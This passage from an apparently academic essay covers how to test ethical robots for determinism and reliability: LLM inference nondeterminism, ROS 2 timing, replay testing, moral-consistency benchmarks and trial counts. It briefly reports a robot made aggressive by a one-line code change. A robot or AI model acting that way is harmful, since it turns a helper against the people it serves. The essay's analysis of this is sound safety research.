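On a shared server, the number of simultaneous requests can change that order. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a graphics processor that adds four numbers for each request. If there is one request, the processor splits the work between two of its units and calculates (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If there are four, each unit handles whole requests and adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in sequence. The results can differ in their last digits, and a language model performs a huge number of such additions for every token.

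Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending a large model from the Qwen3 family the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers. The 1,000 answers first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers changed the calculations to add numbers in the same order regardless of the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical.

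Such tiny differences can change a token only when two candidates have almost the same score. They matter less in easy cases, but in hard moral choices, candidates are likely to have similar scores. The robot might then rescue one walker and not another because more people were using the server at the time, which is morally irrelevant.

Running the model on the robot's own computer removes the other users, but not every cause of variation in its answers. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested vLLM, a common program for running language models, in its default mode. The paper compared vLLM's scores for a prompt calculated from scratch with its scores when intermediate results for part of the prompt were already stored. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores matched exactly in only 3 of 14 comparisons. So a robot's answer could depend on what somebody asked it earlier, even if the new prompt doesn't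 include the earlier question.

### Message timing

A robot's software usually consists of separate components that send each other messages. Many robots use ROS 2 for this, which processes messages according to when they arrive. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo et al., 2026) gives an example in which one component finds objects in camera images and another plans a movement every 20 milliseconds. If the first component takes slightly longer than usual, the planner uses the objects from the previous image instead of the latest one. The movement command may then change, even though neither component contains a random step.

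Teper, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca*, measured how the order of messages varied between runs of a benchmark that imitates the software of a self-driving car. They ran it 20 times for 60 seconds each. The planner received six kinds of message, which form 15 pairs. For 12 of the pairs, the proportion of cases in which one message came before the other shifted by more than 10 percentage points between runs. For three, the usual order reversed completely. The benchmark's components do dummy arithmetic instead of driving, so these figures don't show how often a car would have acted differently. But Teper and colleagues also describe earlier work on real driving software, Autoware.Auto, in which a car told to stop and reverse could process the command to reverse before it had stopped.

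### Sensor noise and learning

Sensor noise can change a robot's action even if its software is deterministic. Suppose a robot must stop when a person is within 2.00 metres, and its distance sensor has an error of up to 2 centimetres either way. If the person is 2.01 metres away, the reading can be anything from 1.99 to 2.03 metres, and the robot stops only if the reading is 2.00 or less. If all errors are equally likely, it stops a quarter of the time. The rule is still deterministic, because each reading always leads to the same action, but an observer sees the robot treat the same person in the same place differently from one trial to the next.

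Learning, by contrast, changes the internal state *s*, so to replay a decision by a robot that learns, a tester needs the robot's weights as they were when it made the decision. If a language model's weights never change but it reads its own notes on earlier conversations before it answers, the tester needs the notes as they were at that moment.

### Replaying a decision

A tester can look for variation by replaying one recorded decision many times.

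1. Freeze the version: the program, its weights and settings, and the hardware. Save the internal state as well.
2. Record the inputs with their arrival times, along with any random draws.
3. Replay the decision many times under the same conditions, restoring the saved state before each run.
4. Compare the actions, and also the intermediate values, such as predicted harms or the scores of tokens.
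5. Change things that should not matter, one at a time: message delays, load on the processor, the number of other requests, and what the computer has stored from earlier ones.

Intermediate values can vary between replays even when the robot's action stays the same. If a robot chooses the rescue in every replay, but its score for the rescue varies between 5.9 and 6.1, its choice may change between replays when another option scores 6.0. With language models, it also helps to compare the wording and the choice separately. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) uses one measure for how often all runs give exactly the same text and another for how often they give the same answer. A robot that always rescues the walker but explains it in different words is consistent only by the second measure.

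Some deviations are so rare that a few replays would probably miss them. In initial tests of a driving simulator, Chance and colleagues found that 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. If a deviation has probability *p* and the runs are independent, the probability that *n* runs all agree is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.003, a tester who stops after 100 runs has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no deviation, compared with 5 per cent after 1,000. Chance and colleagues report the largest deviation because an average would hide the three bad runs.

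Even thousands of replays under the same conditions can miss a cause of nondeterminism that the tester never varied. Qin and colleagues checked whether language-model scores matched bit for bit while varying four conditions. The table shows how many comparisons matched, including results from SGLang, another program for running language models.

| Program and model | Number of requests | How the prompt was divided | Answer processed token by token or together | Part of the prompt stored |
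|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default mode, Llama 3.1 8B | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic mode, Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode, Gemma 3 4B | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| Vosti, either model | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

A tester who varied only the number of requests would have wrongly concluded that SGLang's deterministic mode works. On Llama, its results did match under every condition tested when it used a different method of calculating attention, one of the model's main operations. On Gemma, none of the four production configurations that Qin and colleagues tested matched fully under any condition, although the configurations' developers offer them for deterministic output. A mismatch in the last bits refutes a claim that the robot's calculations are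 identical, even though the robot might still have acted the same way.

The simulator used for the replays can also vary between runs. Chance and colleagues studied CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with cars and pedestrians that followed fixed routes and so made no moral choices. The positions of the cars and pedestrians still deviated between runs, by up to 59 centimetres when a car hit a pedestrian. The deviation stayed below 1 centimetre if the researchers kept the load on the computer to 75 per cent or less and ignored everything after a collision. In the hole scenario, the robot collides with the walker on purpose, so a tester could use such a simulator to compare the robot's choices, but not to establish whether the collision saved her.

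When testing the whole robot, a tester can't replay a physical scene exactly, only repeat it as closely as possible and measure how much the robot's actions vary. These trials are still necessary because simulation can miss hardware limitations. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot for grasping space debris that seemed to meet its requirements in simulation until physical tests exposed such limitations.

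### Remedies and their costs

Rounding errors are easy to avoid in a handwritten ethical rule. If designers express harms as whole numbers, such as 1, 2 and 3 instead of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the total is 6 whatever order the program adds them in. The program can then recognise real ties, and it needs a fixed rule for breaking them. Taking the first option in the list is enough only if the program always builds the list in the same order. Chance and colleagues warn that a seemingly unrelated software update can change that order and therefore the route a simulated pedestrian takes.

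If a program has to draw random numbers, engineers can make a run repeatable by fixing the seed, the starting value from which the program generates them. On a shared server, they must also attach the sequence of random numbers to the request. Otherwise, the request can receive different numbers when the server moves it to another position in the queue. Zhao and colleagues solve this problem in their system, CoRun. Repeating a run with one seed does not show what the robot would have done with another, so a tester should try many seeds.

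Fixing the order of arithmetic slows down large language models. In the test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally and 55 seconds with the fixed order, or 42 after some improvements. Zhao and colleagues found that fixing the order could reduce how many answers a server produces in a given time by up to 74 per cent. In one of their tests with 32 requests, it increased the time for each token from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. At that rate, an answer of ten tokens would take almost 0.9 seconds instead of 0.2, and a person could walk about 1.2 metres while the robot waited for the slower answer.

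Some methods of enforcing determinism slow the model less. CoRun adds dummy requests so that the server always handles the same number of requests while generating tokens, which brought the time per token down to 32.6 milliseconds. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needed determinism could cut a whole batch's throughput by 56 per cent, and proposes enforcing determinism selectively. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that LLM-42's system generates answers quickly, checks those that need a guarantee and redoes them where necessary. This would suit a robot that needs repeatable moral choices but not repeatable small talk. However, CoRun's guarantee does not extend to different hardware or software versions, so two robots with the same model but different processors could still make different choices.

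Engineers can remove variation in message timing by scheduling when each component reads and writes. Teper and colleagues ran their benchmark under Lingua Franca, a language that gives messages logical times and processes them in that order, regardless of when they arrive. The order of all 15 pairs was identical in every run. The average time from sensor to command was about 101 milliseconds in every run, whereas under ordinary ROS 2 it ranged from 3 to 87 milliseconds between runs, once the system had started up. The longest delay was about 102 milliseconds under both, so a designer who already plans for the worst case loses little. The method excludes some common designs, such as several components sending messages on the same channel.

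Huang and colleagues prove that fixed times for reading and writing make a ROS 2 program deterministic, but they assume that each component always returns the same output for the same input. A component that consults a language model on a shared server violates this assumption, so the guarantee no longer holds. Some tools of this kind are intended only for testing. *RSLCPP* (2026) makes simulations repeatable by running all components in a single process, but its developers did not design it to improve determinism in real-world deployments.

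Scheduling cannot remove sensor noise, but designers can choose where the noise affects the robot's behaviour. If the robot with the 2-centimetre error stops at any reading up to 2.02 metres, it always stops for a person within 2.00 metres. Its behaviour varies only when the person is between 2.00 and 2.04 metres away, where the worst result is an unnecessary stop. Freezing the weights removes variation due to learning, but the robot then repeats its mistakes until somebody updates it.

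### Whether determinism is the right demand

Alaieri and Vellino make determinism a condition of trust, and it does support trust. If a deterministic robot rescued the walker once, it will do so again in the same state with the same inputs, so its past behavior is evidence of its future behavior. Engineers can also reproduce a deterministic robot's faults and check that they have fixed them, whereas Huang and colleagues note that a fault caused by timing may not reappear when engineers repeat the test.

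A deterministic robot can still be unpredictable or consistently wrong. An observer who cannot measure distance to the centimetre cannot always predict whether the robot with the 2.00-metre threshold will stop. A robot with the mistyped collision score of 40 would let the walker fall every time. Qin and colleagues note that a system can satisfy their own definition while always calculating the wrong scores.

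Alaieri and Vellino can reply that they ask for predictability and good decisions as well as determinism. That answers the objection, but it also means that determinism is only one of their requirements, and it may not be the most important. A robot that sometimes passes a person on the left and sometimes on the right is not deterministic, but if its principle permits both, nobody has a moral complaint. Model checking can still prove that such a robot never takes a forbidden action. So it seems more reasonable to require that the same case always receives the same verdict than that it always leads to the same movement.

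Another objection is that chance is sometimes fairer. Suppose two people are walking towards the hole, the robot can save only one, and neither has a stronger claim. A rule such as "save the person detected first" is deterministic, but if the camera detects people in light coats sooner, the robot will always save them over people in dark coats. A lottery would give each person an equal chance.

This is a good reason not to demand a fixed choice in every case, but a robot can hold a lottery and still apply its principle deterministically. The principle would be "if the claims are equal, draw at random", and the draw would count as an input. Given the same draw, the robot would save the same person, so an investigator could replay the decision from the log. An observer could predict the odds but not the result, as in any fair lottery. The draw should come from a source the operator cannot control,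 since anyone who chose the random seed could determine who is saved.

Accidental variation is not a lottery of this kind. The two continuations in the Feynman test split 992 to 8, so their chances were unequal, and nobody had chosen those odds. If a robot's choice between two people depends on server load, one of them may have almost no chance of rescue, without a reason that anyone could defend to her.

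The objection that freezing a robot's weights stops it from learning is harder to answer. If the robot misjudges how frail people fall, it will keep misjudging it. Alaieri and Vellino value learning partly because it may improve decisions. They also argue that people can assign responsibility to robots largely because robots can learn from their mistakes, and that a robot is morally responsible only for choices that humans have not deterministically programmed. On their account, making a robot's choices deterministic may make it easier to trust while leaving responsibility with its makers and users.

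Their compromise, fixed rules that limit what a learning robot can do, keeps only the worst failures predictable. An alternative is to let robots learn between versions instead of between decisions. The makers collect records from robots in use, train a new version on those records, and replay old decisions on both versions. They then examine each decision that has changed and release the new version only if they can justify the changes. Each version is deterministic while it is in use, and the robots still improve, but each improvement has to wait for the next release. A care robot that learns that its usual way of catching a patient bruises her should not have to wait that long to stop. Its makers could let it adjust a few settings immediately, such as how firmly it grips, and log each change, while its ethical rules and their order of priority stay fixed until the next version.

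## Measuring reliability across situations

A robot that always makes the same choice in the same situation can still fail when the situation changes slightly. To measure its reliability, testers have to try many situations, and the result depends heavily on which ones they try. In the 2014 trials of the consequence engine, the rescuer always saved a single robot playing a person. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in only about 58 per cent of 33 runs, and both in 9 per cent.

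### What went wrong in the physical trials

Winfield and colleagues started the two "humans" at equal distances from the hole, both heading towards it. In one published run, the rescuer had detected danger to both by 5.7 seconds, and by 10.5 seconds it had missed its chance to save either. In a published run with one "human", the rescuer intercepted the "human" about 1.6 seconds after detecting the danger. Lack of time probably doesn't explain why the rescuer saved neither, though the comparison is rough because the starting positions differed. Winfield later described a run in which the rescuer could easily have reached one of them.

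The principle was part of the problem because it made rescuing one as good as rescuing the other, and the program had no rule for breaking the tie. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out such a rule because they thought it should have an ethical basis rather than an engineering one.

A tie need not have led to failure, since either rescue would have been better than none. But the robot could change its choice every half second, while its simulation looked 10 seconds ahead and assumed that it would carry out each candidate action. The robot therefore predicted its own behaviour badly, because a prediction that it would save the first robot was correct only if it kept heading for that robot. The simulation also assumed that the other robots would keep moving in a straight line at the same speed, but that mattered less because the robot corrected this forecast every half second as it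 approached.

Time limited how often the robot could save both "humans". When small differences in position or timing made the danger to one appear first, the robot went to that one and could save the other only if enough time remained. In some of the 16 runs with one rescue, a second may have been physically impossible. A fair measure would compare each run with the best result possible in that run. If at least one rescue was always possible, the success rate by this measure is between 9 and 58 per cent.

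The successes depended on noise, so a more precise experiment with perfectly symmetrical starts might have produced fewer rescues. One remedy would be for the robot to choose at random which of the two to rescue and keep to that choice unless its predictions change. This would also test whether indecision caused the failures, since most of them should disappear if it did.

Later trials used humanoid robots. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, ran four experiments with two NAO robots and reported that one could prevent the other from coming to harm in simple scenarios. These experiments again relied on external tracking, so they did not test whether a robot could recognise a person in danger with its own sensors. Winfield's *Could we make a moral machine* describes a demonstration in which an indecisive robot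 faces a dilemma and can save both "humans". This shows that a double rescue is possible, but not how often it would happen.

### Contradictory answers from language models

Testers can put a language model through far more situations than a physical robot, although usually only in text. *Incoherent by Design* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tested whether models reason consistently within one ethical theory. It used four scenarios. In one, a dying woman with dementia asks where her late husband is, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. Each scenario came with three questions that hinted at deontology, three at utilitarianism and three at virtue ethics, without naming the theories.

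Three small models, with about 7 to 20 billion weights each, answered each question. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into logical statements, with symbols for what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. The researchers then checked each pair of answers in every set of three for contradictions.

The researchers report contradiction rates of up to 78 per cent, the rate for the deontological questions about the mother, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Across all scenarios and theories, the published results add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18 per cent. Each set had only three answers, so a single odd answer could put two of its three pairs in conflict. The researchers also had only one answer per question, so they could not separate the effect of the wording from the variation a model may show on identical input.

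Another difficulty is that a consistent model could have good reason to give different verdicts on different questions. In one question, the model must judge whether it is right to lie to the mother and violate the duty to tell the truth. In another, it must judge whether it is right to tell her the truth and put a rule above the duty to protect her. These are opposite acts, so a consistent model could approve of one and disapprove of the other. The utilitarian questions about a library budget differ in their facts. In one, funding small branches would greatly increase benefit, and in another, spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use. A utilitarian should take both facts into account, so a change of verdict might be correct.

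Some of the contradictions might also make no difference to what a robot does. When asked about the mother, one model first said that the right choice depended on motives and consequences, then that it depended on weighing honesty against harm and considering long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues treat this as an inconsistency, though a robot could act the same way on both answers. In another worked example, they find a contradiction between a model's answers about dismissing an employee, but their table of results records none for that model and scenario. The 78 per cent therefore does not measure how often models reverse their decisions. To measure that, a tester would have to ask for an action and repeat each question.

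### Inconsistency or a relevant difference

*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly asked 12 models to choose actions as androids in dilemmas based on the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. In three short text dilemmas, each model had to decide whether to sacrifice another android for the sake of humans. The table shows how often three of the models did so, out of 118 samples each.

| Dilemma | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
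|---|---|---|---|
| Push an android in front of a trolley to save a worker | 100% | 100% | 94.1% |
| Push an android in front of a trolley to save data that can save a human | 100% | 100% | 61.0% |
| Shoot an android because a robotics pioneer demands it in return for information | 5.1% | 100% | 0.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude from such patterns that the models' moral reasoning is highly sensitive to context "rather than principled". But a model can apply a principle consistently and still choose differently in different contexts. In the first dilemma, the worker will certainly die unless the android acts. In the third, the information could prevent an unspecified amount of further harm, and the pioneer could share it without any shooting. A model that minimises expected harm might refuse because the benefit is uncertain. One with a rule against giving in to coercion would refuse even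 if the benefit were certain. GPT-4.1 could be applying either principle consistently.

To find out, a tester could change one feature at a time. She could keep the pioneer and his demand but make it certain that the information will save one person. If GPT-4.1 still refuses, uncertainty alone does not explain the refusal. She could then remove the demand and store the information inside the android, so that only destroying the android releases it. If the model now agrees to shoot, the coercion probably made the difference. If its choice depends on whether the text uses the word "push" or "shoot" for an equally destructive act, that would be good evidence of inconsistency.

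Li and colleagues also compared the third dilemma with the matching scene from the game, which included screenshots and dialogue. Nine of the 12 models shot the android significantly less often in the game scene. The drops varied widely in size, with GPT-4.1 mini going from 100 per cent to 0 and GPT-4.1 from 5.1 per cent to 0. The game also supplied information that the short text lacked. One model's explanation mentions that the android's human partner looks uncomfortable and urges it to leave, which might reasonably affect the choice. The shift therefore doesn't prove that the models were inconsistent, but it does make text tests a poor guide to what a robot would do in a richer scene.

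Changes that carry no moral information provide better evidence of inconsistency. The models normally saw 16 screenshots in a grid. When the researchers showed the screenshots separately, Mistral Small 3.2 shot the android in 75.4 per cent of samples instead of 39.0 per cent. The separate images were larger, so the model may have seen more detail, but it is hard to see how extra detail could justify such a change. In another scene, o3-mini chose to take a violent man's gun 64.4 per cent of the time when that option came first and 39.0 per cent when it came second.

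The benchmark's summary score hides effects like these. Li and colleagues define stability as 1 minus the average strength of the association between the order of the options and the choice. Every model scored above 0.9, but a program that chose at random scored 0.902. The game paused while the models answered, so the benchmark did not test whether they could decide in time. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

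### Consistency without better judgement

Training can make a model more consistent in one respect without improving its judgement. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 model on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the viewpoint of an assigned ethical theory and compared them in pairs. The training rewarded the arguments the model judged best and did not directly reward consistency.

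| Measure on new cases | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice was indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sided with the narrator whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Chose the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more decisive, but it accepted a user's framing more often. The fourth row also tests consistency, because both parties describe the same conflict. After training, the model was less sensitive to the order of the options but about as sensitive as before to who was speaking. A care robot with this weakness might settle a dispute between two patients in favour of whichever one talked to it.

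The improvement did not even extend to other tasks involving order. When the trained model compared pairs of arguments written by people, its preference changed with their order in 38.5 per cent of pairs, up from 29.9 per cent before training. Putting four chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt reduced order-dependent verdicts to 2.1 per cent, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29.0 per cent of cases. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used one small model and trained each version only once, so these figures may not hold for other models. Still, a tester who did nothing but swap the options would have wrongly concluded that the model's judgement had improved.

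### Choosing test cases

Testers need cases where the verdict should change as well as cases where it should stay the same, because a robot that always stands still is perfectly consistent. The robot's supposed principle determines whether the verdict should change in a given case. The table starts from the hole scenario, where a robot that minimises harm collides with the walker to save her, and a robot that never collides with people stands still.

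| Change to the scenario | Robot that minimises harm | Robot that never collides |
|---|---|---|
| The walker wears a light coat instead of a dark one | Still collides | Still stands still |
| The same options appear in a different order | Still collides | Still stands still |
| The hole is too shallow to hurt anyone | Now stands still | Still stands still |
| The robot can block the hole without touching her | Now blocks the hole | Now blocks the hole |

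A tester should report both how often the robot's decision stays the same when it should and how often it changes when it should. A robot that always stands still scores 100 per cent on the first measure and 0 on the second. One that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin scores about 50 per cent on both.

Some changes are harder to classify. Li and colleagues rewrote their dilemmas so that the model stated a preference about what another android should do. In the text version of the pioneer's demand, the share of answers in favour of shooting rose from 38.1 to 91.5 per cent for Gemma 3 27B and fell from 87.3 to 50.0 per cent for o3. This change should make no difference if a model's principle is to minimise harm whoever causes it, but it could if the model follows a rule that concerns only the chooser's own acts.

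Changing details of a situation can also rule out explanations unrelated to ethics. For example, a model's training data may have included accounts of what players usually do in the game, and the model may simply be reproducing them. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced the characters' names in the text dilemma. They found no consistent shift in choices across models, which makes it less likely that memorization of the game drove those choices.

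Conditions that are harmless separately can cause a failure together, so testers must also combine them. The number of combinations doubles with each added condition, so a common shortcut is to cover every pair of conditions instead. Suppose the conditions are dim light, a wet floor and a second walker. Four tests cover all the pairs: one with none of the conditions, and one for each choice of two. But no test has all three, so a failure that needs all three would go unnoticed. If a failure would be serious and the number of conditions is small, testing every combination is safer.

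Testers should also look for cases near the point where the verdict changes. The two-person trials put the robot almost exactly at a tie, which a random selection of everyday scenes would rarely do. Difficult cases like this help testers find faults, but the failure rate on them is not the failure rate in normal use. To estimate that, testers need a separate sample that represents the situations the robot will meet.

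### How many trials are enough

Suppose that a robot fails in each trial with probability *p*, and that the trials are independent and representative of its future use. As with rare deviations between replays, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p* needs enough trials for this probability to be 5 per cent or less:

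*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this gives 2,995 trials. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 33 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

The 95 per cent confidence level means that a robot that fails at least once in 1,000 trials on average would have no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing all 2,995. It does not mean that the robot has a 95 per cent chance of failing less often than that. If the robot fails once during the test, the tester needs 4,742 trials in total to reach the same conclusion. At one minute per trial, including resetting the scene, 2,995 physical trials take about 50 hours. Simulated trials are faster, but their results depend on how accurate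 the simulator is.

Winfield and colleagues do not give the number of runs with one "human". If there were 33, as in the trials with two, a perfect record would still be compatible with a failure rate of almost 9 per cent. The robot's chance of saving at least one of two is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from about 41 to 73 per cent.

Smaller differences between two conditions take more samples to detect. Li and colleagues used 118 samples for a choice between two options, 59 in each order. This gives a 90 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, such as a model choosing an option 65 per cent of the time when it comes first and 35 per cent when it comes second. To have the same chance of detecting a difference between 55 and 45 per cent, they would have needed more than 1,000 samples. If researchers make many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. When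 Li and colleagues compared the model's choices as an agent and as an observer, 18 of the 35 comparisons were significant, but only 13 remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

Even a small error rate matters when a robot makes many decisions in a row. If its perception is correct in 98 per cent of independent decisions, the probability that it is correct in 100 in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. A robot that decides every half second makes 100 decisions in 50 seconds. For a 95 per cent chance of getting all 100 right, its perception would have to be correct about 99.95 per cent of the time. A single error at the wrong moment could cause harm, though not every error will, since the robot may correct it half a second later.

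### When the figures stop applying

These calculations assume that failures are independent, but failures often share a cause. Suppose a camera always detects people in clear air and never in fog, and that the robot makes 2 per cent of its trips in fog. Its perception is still right in 98 per cent of decisions. If the errors were independent, the robot would get through a trip of 100 decisions without an error only 13 per cent of the time. Because fog causes them all, it makes no errors on 98 per cent of trips and gets every decision wrong on the rest. Shared causes also make a second sensor less useful. Two sensors that each miss a person 2 per cent of the time would both miss her in 0.04 per cent of cases if their errors were independent. If fog causes all the misses, both sensors miss her in 2 per cent of cases, 50 times as often.

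Shared causes also reduce the value of repeated trials. A tester might run 3,000 trials by repeating each of 30 scenes 100 times. If success depends entirely on the scene, she has in effect run only 30 trials. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is then 9.5 per cent, rather than the 0.1 per cent that 3,000 independent trials would give. She would learn more by adding scenes than by adding repetitions.

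A robot's reliability can also change when it moves to a new place, even if nothing about the robot changes. Its overall success rate is

*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …,

where *w*₁ is the share of situations of the first kind, *r*₁ is the success rate in them, and so on. Suppose the rescuer always succeeds with one person in danger and saves at least one of two people 58 per cent of the time. In a quiet corridor where 1 per cent of emergencies involve two people, it succeeds in about 99.6 per cent of them. In a busy hall where 20 per cent do, it succeeds in about 92 per cent. Separate figures for each kind of situation let the hall's owner calculate this before buying the robot, whereas a single average from the corridor would mislead her. They do not help with a kind of situation that nobody has tested, such as three people in danger.

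Software updates can make earlier reliability figures useless. Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* describes a robot that stands between two buttons and points to the correct one if a "human" heads for the wrong one. Changing a single line of code made the robot competitive or aggressive without altering its ability to predict consequences. Thousands of successful trials before the change would have been no evidence that the robot was still helpful afterwards. The size of an update is therefore a bad guide to how much testing it needs. Replaying old cases on the new version helps, but it rules out only the faults those cases can reveal.

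### Combining proofs with trials

Proofs can reduce what trials have to establish. Suppose engineers have proved that a robot never selects an action that it predicts will cause a collision if another action is available. When a safe action is available, the robot can then collide with someone only if it misjudges the scene or its motors do not carry out the action it selected. Trials can measure how often each failure happens, and the probability of a collision is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities, even if the failures share a cause.

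For example, 3,688 independent trials of each part without a failure would give 97.5 per cent confidence that each fails less than once in 1,000 times. The engineers could then be at least 95 per cent confident that the combined rate is below 2 in 1,000. This takes more trials than testing the whole robot and gives a weaker limit, but the results are easier to reuse. If the makers change only an ethical rule, they need a new proof but can keep the figures for perception and movement. If they replace the camera, they have to test perception again, but can do much of that with recorded scenes.

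The proof also covers rare combinations of inputs that may never occur in the trials, as long as its model includes them. Trials of the complete robot are still needed to check whether the model left something out, as the 5-by-5 grid did.

Trials can reveal faults that a proof can miss, such as the rescuer's indecision. At each half second, the robot may well have chosen an action that its principle permitted, so a proof about single choices could have succeeded even though both "humans" fell. After finding such a fault, engineers can add a requirement that the robot, once it starts a rescue, continues until the person is safe, the rescue becomes impossible or a better one becomes available. They can try to prove that the robot meets this requirement in every case in the model, then repeat the trials with two people to see whether it saves at least one of them more often.
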